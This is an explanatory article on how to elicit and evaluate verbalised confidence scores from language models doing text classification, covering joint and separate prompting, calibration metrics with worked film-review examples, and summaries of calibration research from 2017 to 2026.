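# Eliciting verbalised confidence from language models in classification: joint and separate prompting

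## What a confidence score in classification means and how it is judged

Text classification means giving each text one label from a fixed list. A large language model, a program that generates text in reply to written instructions, can do this without training on labelled examples. The user writes an instruction that names the labels, adds the text, and reads the label from the reply. Many users also ask the model how sure it is. The model then writes its degree of certainty as text, mostly as a number from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, and this is usually called verbalised confidence. A user can ask for the label and the number in one answer (joint prompting) or ask for the number in a further call (separate prompting).

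*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) includes the prompts used on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The plain prompt lists the two labels, fixes a format for the reply and supplies a sentence such as "too much of the humor falls flat". The confidence version adds an instruction to give a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be true. A short program then splits a reply such as "negative, 95%" into label and number. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that a failed extraction produces a wrong label instead of an error message. One of the 19 language models they tested, DeepSeek V3.2, also gave no confidence score for 55% of items.

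A conventional classifier computes a probability for every class and picks the class with the largest, so the user doesn't have to ask for a confidence score. A prompted language model returns text, so the user needs another way to get a score.

Users mainly want a confidence score so that they can divide the work between the model and people. Someone with 100,000 reviews to classify cannot read them all, but can accept the model's label where confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of combining language models with human annotators, and cites earlier work in which people re-labelled only the items with the lowest confidence and saved 50 to 96% of the cost. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) describes a variant for laboratory data, in which confident labels are accepted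 if they match an existing database and shown to a reviewer if they contradict it, while all low-confidence labels go to curators. Even the confident labels in that paper disagreed with the reference labels in up to 10% of cases, so the scheme depends on how reliable the score is.

### Where the number comes from

Verbalised confidence is a number that a model includes in its reply when prompted. The model generates this number as it generates any other text, so obtaining it requires access only to the model's text output.

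A confidence score can be taken from token probabilities. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The score is the probability it gave to the label it then wrote, such as 0.97 for "negative".

To measure agreement among repeated samples, one sends the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often each label appears. If three of four replies are "negative", the score for that label is 0.75.

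The choice among these sources of confidence often depends on access. None of the 19 commercial interfaces that Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable token probabilities, which leaves repeated sampling and verbalised confidence. Repeated sampling uses many tokens. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiments with the open model Qwen3-32B, four samples used 4 times as many tokens as a single label, while a label with a verbalised confidence used 1.7 times as many.

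*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gives an alignment rule for comparing these scores: the verbalised score, the token score and the record of whether the answer was right must all refer to the same answer to the same question. In the film example, a token probability for "positive" cannot be directly compared with a verbalised confidence in "negative".

### Confidence in the label and probability of the class

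The reply "negative, 95%" attaches a number to whichever label the model chose. A class probability attaches to one fixed class, the same one for every review; here it will be P(positive), the probability that the review is positive. With two classes, one converts into the other. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, give the rule. Write c for the stated confidence:

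- if the label is "positive", P(positive) = c
- if the label is "negative", P(positive) = 1 − c

So a "negative" at 0.95 means P(positive) = 0.05. Suppose the model labels four reviews, and all four labels are right:

| Label | Confidence | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| positive | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| negative | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| negative | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Sorted by P(positive), both positive reviews rank above both negative ones. If an analyst forgets the conversion and treats the confidence scores as P(positive), the negative review with the highest confidence ties with the positive review with the highest confidence. Of the four pairs of one positive and one negative review, one is in the right order, one is in the wrong order and two tie. This is the result expected by chance, even though the model classified every review correctly. The average squared error of the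 probabilities rises from 0.081 to 0.356. Sun and colleagues argue that this mistake accounts for part of the bad reputation of language-model confidence. They found that, after conversion, verbalised confidence ranked cases well for most of the models they tested on three two-class datasets.

A rule that accepts a review only when P(positive) is at least 0.9 refers every review the model labels negative to a person, even one at 0.05, where the model gives a 0.95 probability that the review is negative. The acceptance rule in Sun and colleagues therefore uses the larger of P(positive) and 1 − P(positive), which is 0.95 for that review.

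A reply of "negative, 30%" converts to P(positive) = 0.70, which contradicts the reply's own label. The model may have given a class probability instead of its confidence in the label, or it may have been expressing very low confidence, and the reply doesn't show which. Such replies were rare in that study, where confidence was 0.5 or higher for over 97% of the examples.

With more than two classes, this conversion no longer works. If the labels run from "very negative" to "very positive" in five steps, "neutral, 60%" leaves 0.40 to divide among the other four labels and doesn't show how to divide it. Asking for a probability for every class solves this. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, did so with three models on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They then estimated how the categories varied with features such as the source of the text, using either the full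 set of probabilities or the top label alone. When they corrected the estimates with a small human-labelled sample, the full probabilities gave the smaller error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4 to 20.8% under the simpler of two correction methods. Without any human labels, the full probabilities gave the smaller error in only five of the nine. This suggests that they carry extra information but aren't safe to use uncorrected.

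### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, the probability that the label is right, given a confidence of p, must be p for every p from 0 to 1. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so no single review can show that a confidence of 0.95 was wrong.

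The definition concerns only the chosen label. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) distinguishes this top-label calibration from a stricter kind that covers the probabilities of all classes at once. A model that meets the stricter standard also meets the weaker one, but the reverse doesn't always hold. The difference matters even with two classes. For example, a model might state 0.80 confidence on every review, label half of them positive and half negative, and be right on 90% of its "positive" labels but only 70% of its "negative" ones. Overall, its labels are right 80% of the time, which matches its stated confidence. But the reviews it labels negative have P(positive) = 0.20, and 30% of them are actually positive.

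Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from calibration. It sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model classifies ten reviews, eight with a confidence of 0.95 and two with a confidence of 0.60. It gets seven of the eight right and one of the two.

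| Confidence | Reviews | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. In both rows confidence exceeds accuracy, so this model is overconfident.

The ECE can depend on how the items are binned. If both of the 0.60 reviews had been right, the gap in the second row would be 0.40 in the other direction, and the ECE would be 0.14. With all ten of those reviews in one wide bin, the ECE would be only 0.02, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin and average confidence (0.88) nearly equals accuracy (0.90). Ibrahim and Zaki found that one close ranking between two models reversed when they changed from equal-width bins to bins holding equal numbers of items.

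The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does without bins. For each item, subtract 1 from the confidence if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, square the result, and average over all items. Lower is better. For the ten reviews:

- seven right at 0.95: 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175
- one wrong at 0.95: 0.95² = 0.9025
- one right at 0.60: 0.40² = 0.16
- one wrong at 0.60: 0.60² = 0.36

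The sum is 1.44 and the Brier score is 0.144, with nearly two thirds of it coming from a single confident mistake. With two classes, the score is the same whether it is calculated from confidence and correctness or from P(positive) and the true class. When the predicted class is negative, converting between the two subtracts both numbers from 1, which leaves their squared difference unchanged. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors over all classes, which doubles the score in the two-class case (0.288 here). Brier scores from two papers, or from two kinds of model within one paper, can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

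### Discrimination and selective prediction

Calibration does not measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and the common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, AUROC is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, plus half the share of tied pairs (*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, 2019). A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

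The ten reviews contain eight right labels and two wrong ones, which gives 16 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The seven right labels at 0.95 all rank above the wrong one at 0.60, for 7 points, and tie with the wrong one at 0.95, for 3.5 points. The right label at 0.60 ties with the wrong one at 0.60, for half a point, and ranks below the wrong one at 0.95, for no points. The total is 11 points out of 16, an AUROC of 0.6875. Half the pairs here are ties, and ties are common in practice because language models tend to use only a handful of different numbers.

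Merdjanovska and colleagues measured AUROC for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets with fixed labels. It was 0.661 for verbalised confidence, 0.623 for token probabilities and 0.573 for agreement among four samples. Papers on two-class problems sometimes report a different AUROC, which measures how well P(positive) separates positive from negative items. A model can score well on this measure and still give its mistakes the same confidence as its correct labels.

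Most users intend to use confidence scores for selective prediction, in which they accept a label when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstain and refer the item. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a score, together with a threshold. Coverage is the share of items accepted, and selective accuracy is the share of accepted items that are labelled correctly. Some papers instead report the error rate among accepted items, which they call risk. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and, if the score separates correct labels from incorrect ones, raises selective accuracy.

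With a threshold of 0.9, the film classifier accepts eight of the ten reviews and gets 87.5% of them right, compared with 80% if it accepts all ten. A perfect ordering would rank the eight correct labels first, giving 100% accuracy at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall, here 12.5 percentage points, the selective classification gap. In a larger example, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.0731 over 1,218 test prompts. The rate falls to 0.0256 among the most confident 80% of answers, and the most confident 35% contain no errors.

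A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated yet give no help in selecting which labels to accept. If the film classifier gave the same ten labels but stated 0.80 every time, its ECE would be zero, because its accuracy is also 0.80. But all 16 pairs would tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would accept either all ten reviews or none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy. The table compares this constant score with the original one and a recalibrated version, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group.

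| Confidence on the ten reviews | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on eight, 0.60 on two | 0.08 | 0.144 | 0.6875 |
| 0.875 on eight, 0.50 on two | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.6875 |
| 0.80 on all ten | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The constant score has a better ECE than the original but the worst Brier score of the three, because the Brier score also depends on how well the confidence scores separate the better group of labels from the worse. In the middle row, recalibration removes the overconfidence but leaves the reviews in the same order, so a threshold can make only the same choices as before. Rabanser and Papernot prove that order-preserving recalibration never changes these choices. In their image-classification experiments, a standard correction called temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but left the selective gap almost unchanged.

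Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since it ignores the scores' actual values. That seems right for a user who chooses a threshold from those values, such as accepting labels scored 0.95 or higher because one error in twenty is tolerable. A user with a few hundred hand-labelled reviews can instead test thresholds on them and keep whichever gives an acceptable error rate, so only the order of the scores matters.

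The first kind of user runs a risk with current models. Ibrahim and Zaki asked 19 language models for a label and a confidence score in the same call, on 15 classification tasks from social science. The median ECE ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On the median task, a threshold of 0.9 kept 19% of items for Claude Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 95%, and 86% for GPT-5.6 Luna, with an accuracy of 64%. A low ECE did not guarantee that the scores were useful. The study also tested a small model built to return class probabilities directly, and its median ECE of 0.128 was lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models. Yet its confidence had almost no value for ranking, and on the median task it put no items above 0.9.

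## The calibration research behind the prompts

Researchers measured the confidence of neural networks years before anyone could ask a network to state it in words. This section covers work from 2017 to 2024. The models in that work are long out of date, but today's prompts still follow its designs.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana showed that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. By 2017 this no longer held. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The 5-layer network, an older design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

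"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that calibration got worse as networks were made deeper or wider. The paper attributes this to training, which penalises a network for putting too little probability on the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the easy way for it to reduce the penalty further is to become more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

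The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, uses a single number. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

confidence = largest value, over classes k, of exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ [sum over all classes j of exp(z_j ÷ T)]

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger T makes them more equal. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "negative" a score of 3 and "positive" a score of 0. Its confidence in "negative" is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 2.5. The class with the largest score stays the same, so accuracy does too. To choose T, one tries values on labelled examples that the network has not trained on and keeps the value that makes the true labels most probable.

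On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. On film reviews, it cut the ECE of a text classifier from 0.066 to 0.018 with two labels and from 0.067 to 0.026 with five. All three are classification tasks with fixed labels. But the method requires the logits, so someone who sees only a model's text can't use it.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied the calibration of language models at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They began with multiple-choice questions, the part of their work closest to classification. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model had to reply with one, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because the models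 chose it too rarely. Label lists that include "other" may have the same problem.

They then turned to questions without listed options, such as trivia, arithmetic and programming, and measured confidence in an answer as follows:

1. Give the model a question and let it generate an answer.
2. Write a new prompt containing the question and this "proposed answer".
3. Ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False.
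4. Read the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". This is P(True).

The new prompt leaves out who proposed the answer, and a language model has no explicit way to tell its own text from anyone else's. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5 without examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 worked examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped on questions with short answers. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 0.5 than it was overall.

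P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model would answer a question correctly, estimated without a proposed answer in the prompt. The model needed training to estimate it. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues generated 30 answers and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the training data contained that question 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained it to predict the label.

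After training on trivia, P(IK) separated trivia questions that the model mostly got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. On a story-completion task left out of training, the AUROC was only 0.606, but it rose to 0.853 when training included that task. The researchers also tried asking in words, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with replies in steps of ten from 0% to 100%. They dropped this version because early experiments showed no major gains.

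The two measures correspond to two ways of prompting a classifier. A separate prompt based on P(True) shows the model a film review with the label "negative" and asks whether the label is right. A prompt based on P(IK) shows the review alone and asks how likely the model is to label it correctly. Only the first prompt lets the model consider the particular label. The model can answer the second from how hard the review looks, and the researchers conceded that P(IK) might partly measure difficulty in general. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

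Neither measure was verbalised confidence in its final form. P(True) came from a token probability and P(IK) from the extra output.

### Teaching GPT-3 to write a confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to write its confidence as a number, because token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. If a model could express the same claim in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even when the claim is almost certainly true. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can also have a high probability if it follows naturally from wrong reasoning.

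The wording problem is smaller in classification, because a fixed list gives each label one wording. Applying the evidence from this experiment to classifiers therefore needs some care.

After an arithmetic question such as "What is 952 − 55?" and GPT-3's answer, 897, the model had to write a confidence such as 61%. The questions covered 21 kinds of problem, split into narrower types by number of digits and format. To build the training set, Lin and colleagues took 100 questions of each narrow type in the training group and recorded GPT-3's answers. The share of correct answers became the target for the whole type. If GPT-3 got 59 of 100 right, the target was "59%" after all 100 answers, including the 41 wrong ones. An easy item such as "10 × 10 = 100" might get too low a target because GPT-3 failed most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

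They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 such examples of addition and subtraction, then tested it under distribution shift, meaning on questions unlike those in training. One test set used multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the set with several right answers, so a well-calibrated model had to be more confident on that set.

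The table gives the Brier score and a version of ECE with equal numbers of items in each bin. Lower is better for both.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier | ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Token probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
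| One constant value | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The written percentages did clearly best on questions with several right answers, though they were still too low. On multiplication and division they had the worst ECE of the four, and a constant had about the same Brier score. Lin and colleagues call the result moderate calibration under a substantial shift, which seems fair. But the clear advantage came on questions where probability spreads over many correct answers, which is rare when a classifier must choose one label from a list.

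A simple statistical model that used only features such as the number of digits and the type of operation did worse than the fine-tuned GPT-3 on both test sets, though only narrowly on the one whose questions had several right answers. So GPT-3 had learned more than a rule about large numbers. It also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training data, an early sign that models use few distinct confidence values.

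*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. In one question-answering experiment, the confidence was an average over the ten possible first decimal digits, weighted by their token probabilities. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of data and cut the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar kinds.

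### Why people began to ask in words

Most people who use language models neither train them nor run them on their own computers. From 2023 onwards, these users turned towards verbalised confidence because training on human feedback could make token probabilities less well calibrated, and because those probabilities were difficult to get.

Companies turn a language model into a chat assistant partly by having people rate its replies and training it to produce replies that score well. Kadavath and colleagues checked one such model and found it very poorly calibrated. They weren't surprised, because this training pushes probability towards whichever reply earns the most reward. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations, so much of that model's miscalibration came from logits that were too large. They warned that more intensive training might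 cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

A user without access to logits can't apply that fix. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked chat models directly for a confidence score. Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of such prompts in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024).

Access to token probabilities is still limited. Ibrahim and Zaki could not get usable ones for any of the 19 language models in their study, all of which they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. This reflects the route of access more than the models, since some of them, such as Llama and Qwen, have public weights, and anyone who runs those on their own hardware can read the probabilities. Some commercial interfaces also return them. *I-CALM* (2026) obtained them for GPT-4o mini, an older model, directly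 from OpenAI.

Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether asking for a confidence score affected the labels. Across 48 comparisons on three pilot tasks, the extra line in the prompt changed accuracy by a median of +0.2 percentage points, and the median absolute change was 1.7 points.

### The verdict depends on the text before the answer

Where both verbalised confidence and token probability are available, studies disagree about which is better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang suggest that part of the disagreement arises because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, which varies between studies.

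Kim and Kang used five open models and four question-answering datasets, which makes 20 settings. In each, the model gave a short answer and a probability in a single reply. They then computed the answer's token score with different text before it, keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the record of whether the answer was right the same. One version had only the question, and another had the full prompt that had produced the answer. For an answer of several tokens, the score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so longer answers didn't automatically score lower.

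| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Verbalised confidence ranks answers better than the token score in the second row and worse than the one in the third. In 8 of the 20 settings, the winner on AUROC changed by more than chance could explain, and the winner on ECE did so in 8 settings as well. The two token scores have nearly equal ECEs but err in opposite directions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was always too high.

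The instruction to reply with a short guess caused most of the change in ranking, and the request for a probability caused almost none.

This was free-text question answering. Kim and Kang also ran two of the datasets as multiple choice, where the model replied with the letter of one of four options. Changing the text then moved the ECE comparison by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B. The winner on AUROC never changed. Both multiple-choice prompts already told the model to reply with one letter, much as a classification prompt tells it to reply with one label, so the problem is probably smaller for classifiers, though at least one model is an exception.

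#### Confidence in supplied answers

A further test examined what affects the model's stated confidence. The researchers supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. The answers came from the dataset's reference list, another model's mistakes, or an unrelated question.

The models gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of only 0.183. But they gave a correct reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of these pairs both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. Wording mattered more than correctness, since on one trivia dataset the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's.

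Asking a model to check a proposed label relies on the same ability. A fixed list of labels removes most of the variation in wording, but the wrong labels are often plausible, and these models were poor at telling plausible wrong answers from correct ones. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models.

### Verbalised and token scores on fixed labels

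Cook and Song (November 2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, made the comparison on classification tasks. They tested 11 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Two datasets contain customer or user requests, and the other three contain newsgroup posts, factual claims and film reviews. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the models wrote no reasoning.

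They asked for verbalised confidence either as a percentage or as a rating on a five-step Likert scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". They converted the five ratings to 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. For token scores, they computed the probability of every label on the list and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one.

They also tested P(True). In the film-review version, the prompt contains the instructions, the review "no movement , no yuks , not much of anything", the label "negative", and a question about whether an annotator who gave that label was correct. The model isn't told that the label is its own.

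The table gives averages over nine of the models, without the two smallest Llama models.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, written before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage, written after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Likert rating, written after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
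| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Token probability of the full label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |

Likert ratings have the best ECE and Brier score, but they separate right labels from wrong ones much less well than token probabilities do. Cook and Song attribute the lower AUROC to the coarse scale. The good ECE may partly result from how the ratings are converted to probabilities. "Very confident" counts as 80%, which is close to the average accuracy of about 72%, and a score that stays near overall accuracy has a low ECE even if it doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

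The calibration advantage is also an average over models. The lowest ECE for any single model was 0.053, which Qwen 3.5 9B achieved with token scores, along with an AUROC of 0.793. The lowest ECE for Likert ratings was 0.107, from Gemma 4 31B, with an AUROC of 0.673. A user with token probabilities and some labelled examples could probably improve the calibration of those probabilities further with temperature scaling, which the study didn't try. This kind of correction would not recover the ranking information that a coarse rating leaves out.

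These results conflict with those of Merdjanovska and colleagues, who found that verbalised confidence performed slightly better than token probabilities for Qwen3-32B. For the same model, Cook and Song report an AUROC of 0.703 for a percentage written after the label and 0.772 for token probabilities. The two studies used different prompts and collections of datasets, and either difference could explain the reversal.

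## Joint prompting: the class and the confidence in one answer

A complete joint prompt for the film reviews could read:

```
Classify the sentiment of the film review below.
Possible labels: "positive", "negative".
Also state how likely it is that your label is correct, as a
whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right).
```

Reply with one JSON object in this format and nothing else:
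{"label": "...", "confidence": ...}

Review: too much of the humor falls flat
```

JSON is a text format with named fields that a program can read reliably. A valid reply here is `{"label": "negative", "confidence": 95}`.

### What each field depends on

The model writes this reply from left to right, and each token depends on the prompt and on whatever the model has written so far:

1. It writes the opening bracket and the field name "label". The format leaves almost no choice.
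2. It picks the label. The probabilities might be 0.97 for "negative" and 0.03 for "positive", and they depend only on the prompt.
3. It writes the field name "confidence", again with almost no choice.
4. It picks the number, either as one token or digit by digit. The text before the number now includes the word "negative".

Write x for the text, y for the label and c for the confidence. The probability of the whole reply is then

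P(y, c | x) = P(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

If the format puts the confidence field first, the model picks the number before it has written a label, and the product becomes

P(y, c | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

These two products are equal for any single joint distribution, but the two formats are different prompts, and a model's joint distribution may differ between them. When the label comes first, the number can be an estimate of how likely that particular label is to be right. When the confidence comes first, the model hasn't yet written a label, so the number can only be an estimate of how likely the model is to get this review right, which mostly means how hard the review looks. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) and P(IK) differ in the same way. The label in the second format also depends on the number, so a model that has just written 55 might choose a different label than if it had written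 nothing.

Suppose "negative" has a 60% chance of being right for an ambivalent review, and the model, with some randomness in its output, writes "negative" in 60% of its replies. With the label first, the ideal confidence is 60% after "negative" and 40% after "positive". With the confidence first, a single number has to cover both labels, and the ideal is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52%. If the user turns the randomness off, the model always writes "negative" and the ideal confidence is 60% in either order. The order then matters only if the model cannot yet predict, while writing the number, which label it will write.

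The order seems to matter somewhat. In Cook and Song's tests on fixed labels, a percentage written after the label separated right labels from wrong ones slightly better than one written before it.

All this assumes left-to-right generation. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. These models can finalise an answer before the reasoning that precedes it in the text, so the order of JSON fields doesn't show which one the model finalised first. An ordinary model that reasons before it writes the JSON may name a label in its reasoning, and then both fields depend on that label, whatever their order.

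### Whether the model has already chosen

One objection is that the model may have selected a label internally before it writes anything, in which case a number in the first field could still refer to that label.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found some support for this. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, yes/no questions about sums and had it write a few lines before answering. At each token they compared the probabilities the model would give to a "yes" ending and a "no" ending. They counted the preference as stable from the first token at which the eventual answer had a probability of at least 0.88 and after which it stayed more probable than the other answer.

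The preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the answer, on average, depending on the version of the task. When the question was whether one sum exceeded another, the preference was stable by about token 6 and the answer appeared around token 37. When the question was whether four numbers had an even sum, the preference became stable only around token 26 of 43, after the model had written part of its working. The preference matched the answer the model later gave, even when that answer was wrong. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites several other studies in which, before the reasoning began, researchers read a model's answer from its activations, the numbers the network computes for each token.

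The objection probably holds for easy reviews, but it is weaker for ambivalent ones, which users most want the score to pick out. If the label is drawn at random from two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, no label has been chosen before the draw. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice. It gives the example of a guessing game in which a model answers "7" when asked for its secret number but may not have held that number beforehand.

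An early preference also helps only if the model uses it when writing the number. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked seven models for their confidence before and after answering. AUROC was higher afterwards in 20 of 21 combinations of model and subject. For the five open models the gains were small, from 0.02 to 0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained most, from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics, but was also the one exception, with a fall from 0.77 to 0.70 on logical reasoning. The two confidence ratings came from separate calls on question answering, and the first call told the model not to solve the problem. A confidence-first JSON format doesn't include that instruction, so the gap there may well be smaller.

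### Training both numbers: CALIBER

Stating confidence first is useful when answers are long, because a program can stop the model or pass the question to a stronger one before the answer is written. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to state confidence first and needed only about 10 tokens to get the number, more than 92% fewer than methods that answer first. This saves almost nothing when a classifier writes only a label.

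Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state both numbers in one reply. The model writes a confidence, then its reasoning, then the answer, then another confidence. Each number has its own target. During training the model answers every question 32 times, and an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. If 24 of the 32 are right:

- the target for the confidence before reasoning is 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75 in all 32 replies
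- the target for the confidence after the answer is 1 in the 24 replies that are right and 0 in the other 8

The reward for each number is 1 − (stated confidence − target)². The model also gets 1 point for a right answer and 1 for keeping to the format. If it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best number to state at the end is again 0.75, since that minimises the average squared error. It can score higher only by finding something in the reasoning or the answer that distinguishes the two.

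In one example, the model stated a confidence of 0.80 before working on a problem about the spread of flu. Its equation gave about 13.5, but the problem required a whole number. The model answered 14, which was wrong, and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

The researchers trained one model of 7 billion parameters and one of 30 billion on 30,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded only the early number and the format for the first 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model and the first 100 with the larger. Without this stage, the early number narrowed to a few values. All 32 replies to a question have the same target for the early number, so the reward for it varied little between replies and the other rewards outweighed it.

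The table shows the trained models' average confidence in their right and wrong replies. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four listed options each, is the closest of the four test sets to classification.

| Test set and model | Before reasoning: right | Wrong | After answer: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.835 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics, 30B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.646 |
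| GPQA, 7B | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.466 | 0.408 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.648 | 0.504 |

Before reasoning, the larger model was almost equally confident whether its answer turned out to be right or wrong. After reasoning, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.222 on mathematics and 0.144 on GPQA.

On mathematics, the smaller model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method that states only one number, and its AUROC of 0.806 was also the highest. For the larger model, the ECE was 0.022. A method that states confidence only before reasoning came close, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence reflected little more than average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to choose which training checkpoint to report, which makes all the methods look better on them. On GPQA and a set of trivia questions,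 which were not used to choose the checkpoint, CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both sizes.

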